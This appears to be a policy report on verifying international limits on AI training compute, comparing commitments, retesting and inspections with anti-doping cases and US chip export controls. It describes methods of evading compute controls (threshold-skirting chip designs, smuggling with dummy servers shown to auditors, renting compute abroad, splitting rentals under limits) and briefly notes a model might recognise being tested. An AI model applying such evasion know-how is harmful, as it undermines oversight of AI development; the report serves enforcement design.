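Suppose a developer logs that a training run used 82 units of compute. It picks a secret number, say 46, and writes the two together as 8246. It squares this number, divides by 997 and sends the inspectors only the remainder, which is 119. Years later, the inspectors ask to see the log. If the developer produces 82 and 46, they repeat the calculation, get 119 and accept the log as unchanged. If it claims to have used only 12 units, 1246 gives a remainder of 187, and they know something is wrong. The secret number protects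 the developer, because without it the inspectors could try every figure from 1 to 99 until one gave the right remainder.

This version is too weak for real use because it has fewer than 1,000 possible remainders. A cheat who tried different secret numbers would soon find that 12 and 67 also give 119. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into one of about 10⁷⁷ possible codes. Its designers intended it to be impractical for anyone to find two files with the same code.

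Like the whistleblower's copy, a commitment fixes the record at an early date, and it doesn't depend on an insider willing to take a risk. But WADA could read the deleted entries in its copy, whereas a code that doesn't match shows only that the record has changed. If the developer sent a separate code for each day's log, inspectors could at least see which day to ask about. A treaty could also punish a missing or altered record as severely as a forbidden training run, so a developer would gain nothing by destroying the evidence.

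A commitment, like a hash, can't show that the record was genuine to begin with. In Moscow the older database still held evidence of the real findings, probably because the laboratory needed it for its own work. A developer that expected inspections could invent its log from the first day, and inspectors would have to rerun parts of the declared training to detect the fabrication. The commitment would still help, because the developer couldn't adjust the log or the saved versions of the model after learning which parts the inspectors had chosen to rerun.

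The parties would also have to agree beforehand on who may open a record, who repeats the analysis and what result counts as proof. Otherwise inspectors could produce a finding that most people would believe but no panel could act on, like the one from the 1999 Tour.

### Retesting an old model

Stored models would let evaluators return to an old case with better methods. Scher and Thiergart say that for countries to evaluate each other's models, the evaluators must have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must work. A commitment helps with the first requirement, because evaluators can check the stored parameters against the code from years before. For security, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only software both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. They warn that existing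 chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

A new testing method can reveal abilities that earlier tests of the same model missed. The DeepSeek model described earlier did much better on a mathematics contest when researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question. An evaluator who had tried only one answer per question would have underestimated it. An old model also can't have been trained on the answers to tests written after its training ended. It might still recognise that it was being tested, but its developer could no longer train it to recognise a particular new test.

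Retesting a model is less straightforward than retesting urine, though. A laboratory that finds a steroid metabolite in a sample from 2012 knows the metabolite was there in 2012. Evaluators who train an old model further to draw out hidden abilities may give it new ones. A rule could limit this training to a small share of the original compute, but the exact share would matter. The reinforcement learning that transformed DeepSeek's score took less than 4% as many chip-hours as the original training. With a 5% limit, evaluators might conclude that the original model had broken a capability restriction, but with a 1% limit they might clear it.

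Applying retests to AI also raises a problem of fairness. The London retests looked for drugs that were already banned in 2012, and an athlete who takes a steroid usually knows it, but a developer may not know what its model could do with methods that nobody has invented yet.

### How soon detection has to come

The IOC can take back a medal and give it to somebody else, but nobody can recall a model once its parameters are on other people's computers. Copying the two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than half an hour. A developer that kept the model to itself could still use it to do research or train a successor, and would keep the results even if inspectors later made it delete the model. The closest equivalent to reallocating a medal would be to give rivals the same model, which would spread the ability that the rule was meant to prevent.

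The delays that sport tolerates would be far too long for enforcing AI limits. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it falls about 1,200-fold in 6.8 years, the average delay for a retested medal. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then take less than 10²³ FLOP, which is a tenth of the draft treaty's cap. By the time anyone proved the violation, many others could legally train a model with the same ability.

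Late proof would still have some value. Many athletes have retired ten years later, but companies usually still have assets to seize. Evidence of an old violation could also justify closer inspection of the same government and show inspectors how it had fooled them, though these benefits would help only in later cases.

In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a set amount of compute. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, the system "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging the other side, and graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of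 market access.

The deadline for a rule of this kind follows from simple subtraction:

latest useful detection = length of the training run − time needed to confirm the violation and respond

If a run takes 100 days and governments need 30 days to respond, inspectors have to find it by day 70. If each inspection has a 20% chance of detecting the run, ten weekly inspections would give them an 89% chance of finding it in time, compared with 36% for two monthly inspections.

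A developer can shorten the run by using more chips. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes nearly 12,000 H100s a hundred days would take 120,000 of them about ten days, which is less time than governments in this example need to respond. But a cluster that large is hard to hide, so inspectors could watch it constantly. The draft treaty's lower cap is a bigger problem, because a data centre with 12,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, and even inspectors stationed on site might not persuade anyone to intervene that quickly. For a cap that low, the chips themselves would have to block unapproved runs from starting, and the technology for this is still speculative.

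Nuclear inspectors similarly base their deadlines on how quickly a country could turn a material into a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows itself a year for material that needs much more processing. An AI treaty could set a short deadline for large clusters and a longer one for small clusters, which need more time to reach the cap.

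Inspectors can't choose these deadlines on technical grounds alone. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

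Faster detection also requires more access, which helps spies. Daley points out that a country must consider what a rival could learn from stored data with future analytical tools as well as current ones. If it responds by sharing less data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more. Commitments reduce the danger only until inspectors open a record, which they would most want to do when the two governments already distrusted each other.

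## The Chinese swimmers' case: what happens when the parties do not trust the enforcer

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's national agency, CHINADA, blamed a hotel kitchen and cleared them all. WADA accepted the decision, and neither agency told the public. When journalists revealed the case in April 2024, WADA drew much of the anger, and the United States has withheld its dues from 2024 onwards. An AI inspectorate could lose the confidence of a major government in the same way, even if its inspectors had worked carefully.

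### Twenty-eight positive tests

*Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024) gives the fullest account. WADA asked Eric Cottier, a Swiss lawyer who has worked as a judge and prosecutor, to investigate its handling of the case. The swimmers were in Shijiazhuang for a national meet. Testers took 60 urine samples from 39 of the 201 competitors, and 28 contained trimetazidine (TMZ), which may protect cells from a lack of oxygen. The concentrations were between 0.1 and 1.7 nanograms per millilitre, and many were close to the smallest amount the laboratory could detect. COVID-19 was spreading in the city, so the laboratory froze the samples for 30 days and didn't report the results until mid-March.

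Chinese authorities then took 910 samples from the hotel where nearly all the swimmers had stayed. They found traces of TMZ on carts for seasoning containers, in a drain and in a ventilation hood, but apparently none in the food. They never learned how the drug got there. They found no staff member who took it, and the nearest factory that made it was more than 200 kilometres away. In June, CHINADA decided that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and committed no violation.

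Even if this explanation was right, CHINADA broke the rules. Under strict liability, a positive test for TMZ is a violation whatever its cause. CHINADA should have notified the swimmers, suspended them provisionally and left them to explain the result. Swimmers who showed they were not at fault would have escaped a ban but lost their results from the meet. WADA has since admitted that CHINADA did not follow this procedure.

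### Why WADA did not appeal

WADA had until 4 August 2021 to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Its science director, Olivier Rabin, obtained data from the drug's original manufacturer and estimated that a swimmer would have had to swallow a few micrograms to produce the higher readings, which seemed to him a lot for accidental contamination. At the end of July, he and his colleague Irene Mazzoni still had doubts, but they could not rule contamination out. Outside lawyers thought an appeal would probably fail, and WADA closed the case with an internal email. Several of the 23 swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals.

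The New York Times, Australia's Daily Telegraph and the German broadcaster ARD broke the story, according to Swimming World's *WADA Says 'Athletes Should Not Have Concerns' Over Chinese Doping Case*. WADA set out its defence in *Contamination case of swimmers from China* (2024), and USADA answered it point by point in *Response to WADA's Flawed FAQ Document*.

| Evidence | WADA's interpretation | USADA's interpretation |
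|---|---|---|
| All the concentrations were very low | Too little to help a swimmer, and typical of contamination | The last traces of a drug taken one to three weeks earlier |
| Some swimmers switched between negative and positive | Incompatible with deliberate use | Normal near the detection limit, where the result depends on how much a swimmer has drunk |
| The swimmers came from different clubs and regions | They had little in common except the hotel | A coordinated programme could cover many regions |
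| Three tested swimmers who stayed elsewhere were negative | The source was in the hotel | 186 of the 201 swimmers stayed there, and not all of them tested positive |

Cottier asked Xavier Declèves, a pharmacologist in Paris, to assess the science. Declèves supported USADA on the second point, finding that results switching between negative and positive were compatible with either explanation. A swimmer who had stopped a normal course of TMZ between 5 and 11 days before the meet could have produced such results. But he thought the circumstances favoured contamination, partly because the swimmers shared a hotel and had no obvious reason to dope so long before competing.

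The hotel evidence is suggestive but not strong. Of the 39 swimmers tested, 16 tested negative. If the hotel made no difference, the chance that three swimmers picked at random would all test negative is 16/39 × 15/38 × 14/37, or about 6%. The three who slept elsewhere also belonged to the same local team, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

One swimmer's record is harder to reconcile with doping, because the swimmer tested negative on 22 December and then positive on all three days of the meet. Going by Declèves's dates, a normal course of TMZ would have had to start after the negative test and end by about 27 December, which is possible but leaves little time.

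USADA has the better argument about the rules. WADA says that an appeal would only have changed "no violation" into "violation without fault", which would not have kept anyone out of the Olympics. It had never brought such an appeal, even in earlier group cases such as the 109 young footballers who tested positive in Mexico in 2011 after eating contaminated meat. USADA replies that an appeal to enforce the mandatory rules was certain to succeed and would have made the case public. WADA fairly points out that USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, has argued against announcing cases in which the athlete is blameless. But Tygart wanted the rule changed, and until it was, WADA's job was to make sure national agencies followed it.

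### A review that both sides claimed

WADA asked Cottier whether it had favoured China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no sign of favouritism or outside interference and judged the decision reasonable. But he called WADA's silence about CHINADA's breaches "curious" and complained that WADA had no proper case file, only long chains of emails.

WADA also helped to prepare the evidence for Cottier's review of its conduct. Its general counsel, Ross Wenzel, who had advised WADA on the same case as an outside lawyer in 2021, sorted some of the files for Cottier. Forensic specialists from the University of Lausanne then drew up more search terms, and WADA ran the searches and sent them the results. The specialists found some further documents, but Cottier concluded that the gaps in the original files did not affect his answers. Cottier did not formally interview any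 WADA employees. The swimmers' samples were still in Beijing, but he decided against retesting them because nobody had alleged that they were false.

Cottier did not decide whether the swimmers had doped, because he thought only the court could do that. CHINADA (2024) nevertheless announced that his report had made clear that this was a case of group contamination. Tygart, in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA’s Full Cottier Report*, replied that the report confirmed his concerns, and called for a new investigation, with neutral third parties choosing its scope and investigator. USADA also objected that Cottier had accepted WADA's information without enough checking. The Lausanne specialists' work answers part of that objection, but they relied on searches that WADA ran and could not establish what WADA's staff had said to one another in person.

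WADA's executive committee later approved reforms in five areas without a dissenting vote, according to WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024), but the American government was not satisfied.

### Who pays for WADA

Governments fund WADA, the Olympic Movement matches what they pay, and both help to run it. FrancsJeux (2025) lists 16 members of the executive committee, five of whom, including the chair and vice-chair, are independent.

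The United States owes WADA $11.4 million for 2024 to 2026, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The payments stopped under President Biden and have not resumed under President Trump. Under WADA's statutes, the country lost its seat on the executive committee in January 2025 for not paying. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that a law signed in February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside auditors have reviewed the agency. WADA told Daily Maverick that it already undergoes routine audits.

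WADA can survive the loss of American dues. In November it approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, an increase of 8.5%. But the unpaid dues for 2026 equal nearly 8% of that year's budget, and the loss would double if the Olympic Movement withheld the matching amount. WADA has already cut some research funding, and Carveth reports that its risk and audit committee now considers finances WADA's biggest risk.

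If WADA accepts the audit, other governments may learn that they can demand one by withholding money, but if it refuses, it looks as though it has something to hide. The United States also has a stake in the case because its swimmers compete with China's for medals. This does not make USADA's objections wrong, but it gives China a reason to discount them.

Russia hasn't paid either, and blames sanctions and frozen bank transfers. Balakirev (2026) reported in *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью* that Russia's sports minister told an interviewer in August that the country's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, could regain its standing with WADA that autumn. But WADA still listed the agency as non-compliant on 6 November, while Russian skiers were returning to international competition, according to *Who Checks Russia’s Skiers?* (Teige, 2026).

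The International Olympic Committee had provisionally lifted its ban on Russia's Olympic committee in July, although Garvey's *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC’s Provisional Ban Lift?* (2026) notes that Russian athletes had begun returning to competition long before. Global News' *Russia at the Olympics?* explains that the ban concerned sports bodies in occupied parts of Ukraine, not doping, so lifting it did not formally contradict the finding that RUSADA was non-compliant. Still, RUSADA's non-compliance has much weaker consequences for Russia if its athletes can compete anyway.

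### Organisers who do better by not looking

*Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) offers a more general reason to distrust sport's own policing. Its game-theoretic model has athletes, an organiser, and customers such as spectators and sponsors. Customers withdraw their support after a doping scandal, but doping causes a scandal only if somebody detects it, so the organiser has a reason not to look very hard. Athletes dope because they expect the organiser to be lax.

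Suppose, with invented figures, that serious testing costs an organiser $1 million and has a 50% chance of exposing a star, which would cost another $30 million in lost sponsorship. The average cost of serious testing is then $16 million. If the organiser hardly tests at all, a journalist might still have a 10% chance of exposing the star. That would cost more, say $40 million, because the organiser would look complicit, but the average cost would be only $4 million, so the organiser does better by hardly testing. If sponsors could see how well each organiser tested, and withdrew $20 million from one that tested badly, serious testing would become cheaper.

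Some sports bodies behave differently from the organiser in the model. Athletics has a separate integrity unit whose reputation depends on catching people, so its incentives differ from the organiser's. The world marathon champion, Peres Jepchirchir, received a three-year ban in November 2026 after admitting she had used EPO.

The Olympic Movement makes money from ticket sales, although WADA itself does not. Cottier found no evidence that anyone had put pressure on WADA over the swimmers, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an enforcer looked and found too little or preferred not to look. An AI company whose share price would fall if it reported a breach has the same incentive as a sports organiser to avoid finding one, and a government that has staked its prestige on that company may have it too.

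### Leaving openly

Some athletes and investors have left the system. The Enhanced Games of May 2026 allowed competitors to use drugs that the Code bans, and offered large cash prizes for wins and world records. The year before, swimming's international federation had adopted a rule that let it exclude anyone who took part. Daily Maverick reported that the event did not have the effect its backers hoped for.

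Athletes who advertise their drug use are easy to detect, and federations can shut them out with little harm to everyone else, because a swimmer at the Enhanced Games cannot take an Olympic medal. A country that openly left an AI agreement would be just as easy to detect, but it would put much more pressure on the other countries to leave too.

### Innocent explanations in AI

Investigators of AI limits would often find apparent violations that could have an innocent explanation, like the contaminated kitchen in the swimmers' case. Honest developers can disagree about how much compute a training run used. To save memory, a developer may have its chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can add about a third to the total. A run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the repeated work would then come to nearly 1.1 × 10²⁶ with it. If the cap were 10²⁶, a developer that left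 out the repeated work would be under it by its own count, but an inspector who included that work would accuse the developer of a violation.

A model can also gain a forbidden ability by accident. Training it to write better software may make it better at breaking into computers. The web contains a lot of text from stronger models, so a new model may learn from them without its developer planning it. A high test score can even be false because the questions were in the training data, a problem AI researchers also call contamination.

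A cheat would offer the same explanations, just as some dopers blame contamination. WADA's spokesperson told Daily Maverick that the contamination defence is becoming more common.

Strict liability would help with some of these cases. A treaty could treat every run over the cap as a violation, require the developer to lock the model away while inspectors investigated, and consider intent only when setting the penalty. But the treaty would have to define exactly which operations count toward the cap, and a developer might lose the use of an expensive model over an honest mistake. Strict liability would be harsher still for a capability restriction, because a developer could break one without knowing it.

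### Would a rival accept an acquittal?

Suppose an American developer exceeds a cap and says it was a mistake. Inspectors find evidence that is three times as likely if the developer made a mistake as if it cheated. The effect on an observer's opinion follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a mistake after the evidence = odds before × 3

An American official who was 90% sure that it was a mistake (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 96% sure after seeing evidence that is three times as likely if it was a mistake as if it was cheating. A Chinese official who started at 20% (1 to 4) reaches only 43% and still thinks cheating more likely, though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. To make the Chinese official 90% sure, the evidence would have to be 36 times as likely if it was a mistake as if it was cheating.

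This assumes both officials trust the inspectors to report the evidence fairly. If the Chinese official believes the inspectors would have cleared the developer whatever they found, the acquittal shouldn't change the official's mind at all. WADA faces this problem with its American critics. It can commission more reviews, but a review by someone it has chosen will persuade mainly those who already trust WADA.

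### Who would judge and who would pay

The AI institutions now taking shape address only part of this problem. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These audits could uncover false reports that a regulator would miss, but much will depend on who picks and pays the auditors. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned some pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard than auditors whom the factories chose and paid. But even an honest auditor in Illinois would be an American checking an American company, and a foreign government would have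 no obvious reason to accept the result.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is international but weak. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Because the signatories have no common limit to enforce, they have not had to decide who would judge a disputed breach. The Call also provides no evidence of whether the United States or China would accept a verdict about the other.

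Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could bring both into the discussion, because they belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the compact to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. It is only a proposal so far, and "independent" is a loose term that WADA also applies to itself.

The draft treaty described earlier goes further, because it gives American and Chinese inspectors a joint say. But if the two governments provided most of the budget, either could weaken the inspectorate by withholding its share after an unwelcome finding. This worry is realistic, since *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes reports that the United States was restricting funds to two leading nonproliferation agencies. The parties could reduce the risk by paying several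 years in advance or by funding inspections through a small levy on AI chips.

### Three ways to make a verdict believable

Joint inspection teams look like the most useful remedy. If foreign investigators had helped take the 910 samples in Shijiazhuang, few people could have suspected China of inventing the traces in the kitchen. Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency since the early 1990s in which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites. The main risk for AI is deadlock, with each side's inspectors defending their own country. A treaty could let either side send a disputed finding to a panel without the other's consent. Anti-doping rules, by contrast, allow only the athlete, WADA and a few bodies connected with the athlete or the event to appeal, so USADA could not take the swimmers' case to court itself.

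Publishing reasons would have far fewer drawbacks. If WADA had announced in August 2021 what CHINADA had found, what doubts remained and why it wouldn't appeal, critics could still have attacked the decision, but they could hardly have called it a cover-up. The publicity would have hurt the swimmers, perhaps unfairly. A company can bear a public inquiry better than a young athlete can, though an AI inspectorate would have to leave out details that would help others copy a dangerous method.

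Each party could also receive the raw evidence and analyse it for itself. This would have helped little in the swimmers' case, because a second laboratory could have confirmed that the urine contained TMZ, which nobody disputed, but could not have tested the food, which was long gone. It could help much more in AI, where a rival's experts could use the developer's stored records to repeat the calculations that led to an acquittal. But the experts could also learn from those records how to build the model. Governments might therefore let a small group of them work on the files in a guarded room and take out only their conclusions.

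The parties should agree on the remedies before the first disputed finding. WADA's board took a small step of this kind in November 2026, ahead of the next Summer Games in Los Angeles in 2028, when it approved limits on a host country's role in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at its own Games.

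## Export controls on AI chips: an existing limit on compute and how it has been evaded

US export controls on advanced AI chips, in force since October 2022, are the only limit on AI compute with a real record of enforcement and evasion. China never accepted them. In the dispute over the swimmers, by contrast, both countries belonged to the same anti-doping system and had accepted its rules.

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send the restricted chips to China. The law binds sellers and anyone who passes the chips on. It doesn't cap what a Chinese developer may train or give American inspectors the right to enter a Chinese data centre. Beijing has little reason to help catch smugglers. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that it denounced a proposed tightening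 in those terms in July 2026. A treaty might face less evasion while its members wanted it to work, because they would have promised to register their chips and admit inspectors. But if a member government decided to cheat, it could help its companies get chips the way Chinese buyers do now.

Ansari points out that the controls work only if somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The controls themselves don't provide a way to do any of these things.

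### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. One was on computing speed, in a measure that regulators now call total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The US export controls of October 2022 restricted chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connections slowed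 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it also slowed the connections on the much faster H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800, and sold the result as the H800.

This was legal, just as it was legal to race with a haematocrit of 49% when the limit was 50%. The H800 was also good enough for frontier work. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train V3, which its researchers later improved with reinforcement learning.

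In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange, so computing speed alone was enough to restrict both chips. It also added limits on TPP per square millimetre of chip, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below a new threshold of 2,400. The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing speed but reads from memory faster, which makes it useful for running trained models. The US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and agreed that summer to let sales resume.

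BIS took a year to close the first gap. Drug testers took more than a decade to do the same for EPO, but only 109 days for the steroid THG once they had a sample. EPO took so long because chemists had to invent a test. BIS already knew about the A800, which Nvidia was selling openly, and spent the year deciding what to do about it. The chips that Chinese companies bought in the meantime stayed in China.

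### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval). This unit compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. If one developer controlled all of this smuggled computing power, it would be enough for more than fifty simultaneous hundred-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

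Indictments and press investigations contain evidence of nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is little more than twice that number, whereas even the lower estimate of doping at Daegu was forty times the rate of positive tests. But the documented cases seem to set the bottom of Epoch AI's range, so its estimate is less independent of those cases than a doping survey is of urine tests.

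An earlier estimate was even less certain. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Part of the evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips.

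Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on sellers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s. Customs statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. Investigators of Russian doping also learned a lot by comparing two versions of the same database.

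### How investigators found the smugglers

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. A minister said the police had acted on an anonymous tip. That August, American prosecutors brought a case in California in which an export control officer had tried to confirm that a shipment had reached its buyer in Singapore and found no such company at the address.

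In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. Prosecutors allege that the group set out non-working replicas for auditors to inspect after the real servers were gone. If so, the auditors inspected substitutes, as the Sochi laboratory did when it tested genuine urine from the right athlete that had not been collected at the competition.

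The slowest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over, but it had announced no charges when the case became a political scandal in November 2026. The scandal began with reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and the Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

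The controls rely heavily on what sellers know about their customers, which creates an incentive problem. A chip company earns as much from a chip that ends up in China as from one that stays in Malaysia, unless the authorities find out. Roche, by contrast, had no stake in doping when it helped testers detect its version of EPO.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power in another country over the internet, so no chip crosses the Chinese border. In November 2026, Chinese developers were trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad because they feared the scandal would lead to tighter rules, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

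The rules tightened within days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. Companies that use the chips only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products to shoppers, don't need one.

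"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, these could perform 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, which is below the European threshold but more than six times the cap in the draft treaty. The rule adds together data centres that work as one system, so a customer can't stay under the limit by dividing a training run among linked sites. A customer might still be able to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies.

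The rule applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of how the chips will be used, which is a weaker standard than sport's strict liability. BIS requires sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but a Chinese company could still hide its ownership behind a chain of shell companies.

BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

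### What China may buy in December 2026

The United States has also loosened its controls. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case in January 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the new rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling the chips to China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

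Congress may soon make the limits harder to relax. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block other licences. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the chips they export.

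None of this was law by 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. That estimate appeared on the morning of the final approval, so the chance is probably higher now.

### Checking where a chip is

The strictest way to track a chip is to make it answer a "ping". A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

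greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Malaysia. A reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip can't appear nearer than it is.

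Dummy servers would fail this check because they have no key. A smuggler who could extract a real chip's key could pass the check by leaving the key on a computer in Malaysia, so the method depends on the chip's security. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China or may have broken down. Sport allows athletes two missed tests in a year, and a regulator could likewise allow a few unresponsive chips in each data centre and send inspectors if there were more.

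Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or what for. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia to train a model, the chips would pass every check.

Accounts from the chip industry conflict on whether pings are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia's staff told him they could do the tracking. Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing. His account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track chips for government audits.

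However, the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose on-site audits instead of pings. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that these audits need only be "periodic", not random or unannounced, and that the department would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound, and the doping cases support it. The Moscow laboratory needed only six days' warning to swap or destroy its samples, and a data centre with advance notice could borrow chips from another site for the day.

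### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Under a treaty, inspectors would need to find where buyers of smuggled chips keep them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examine how hard this would be. They divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. They then ask what happens to each task as the compute needed for a violation falls.

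They argue that monitoring known chips should remain possible, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut off a site's power if nothing else works. Tracking new chips should also remain possible, because so few factories make them that governments could halt production as a last resort. Hidden chips get steadily harder to find, because a smaller data centre looks more like any other building.

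The table combines their descriptions with the amount of training that each site could do in a hundred days at half its peak speed.

| H100-class chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
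| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. In the test behind this figure, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a building that size rarely has cooling towers. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a hundred chips.

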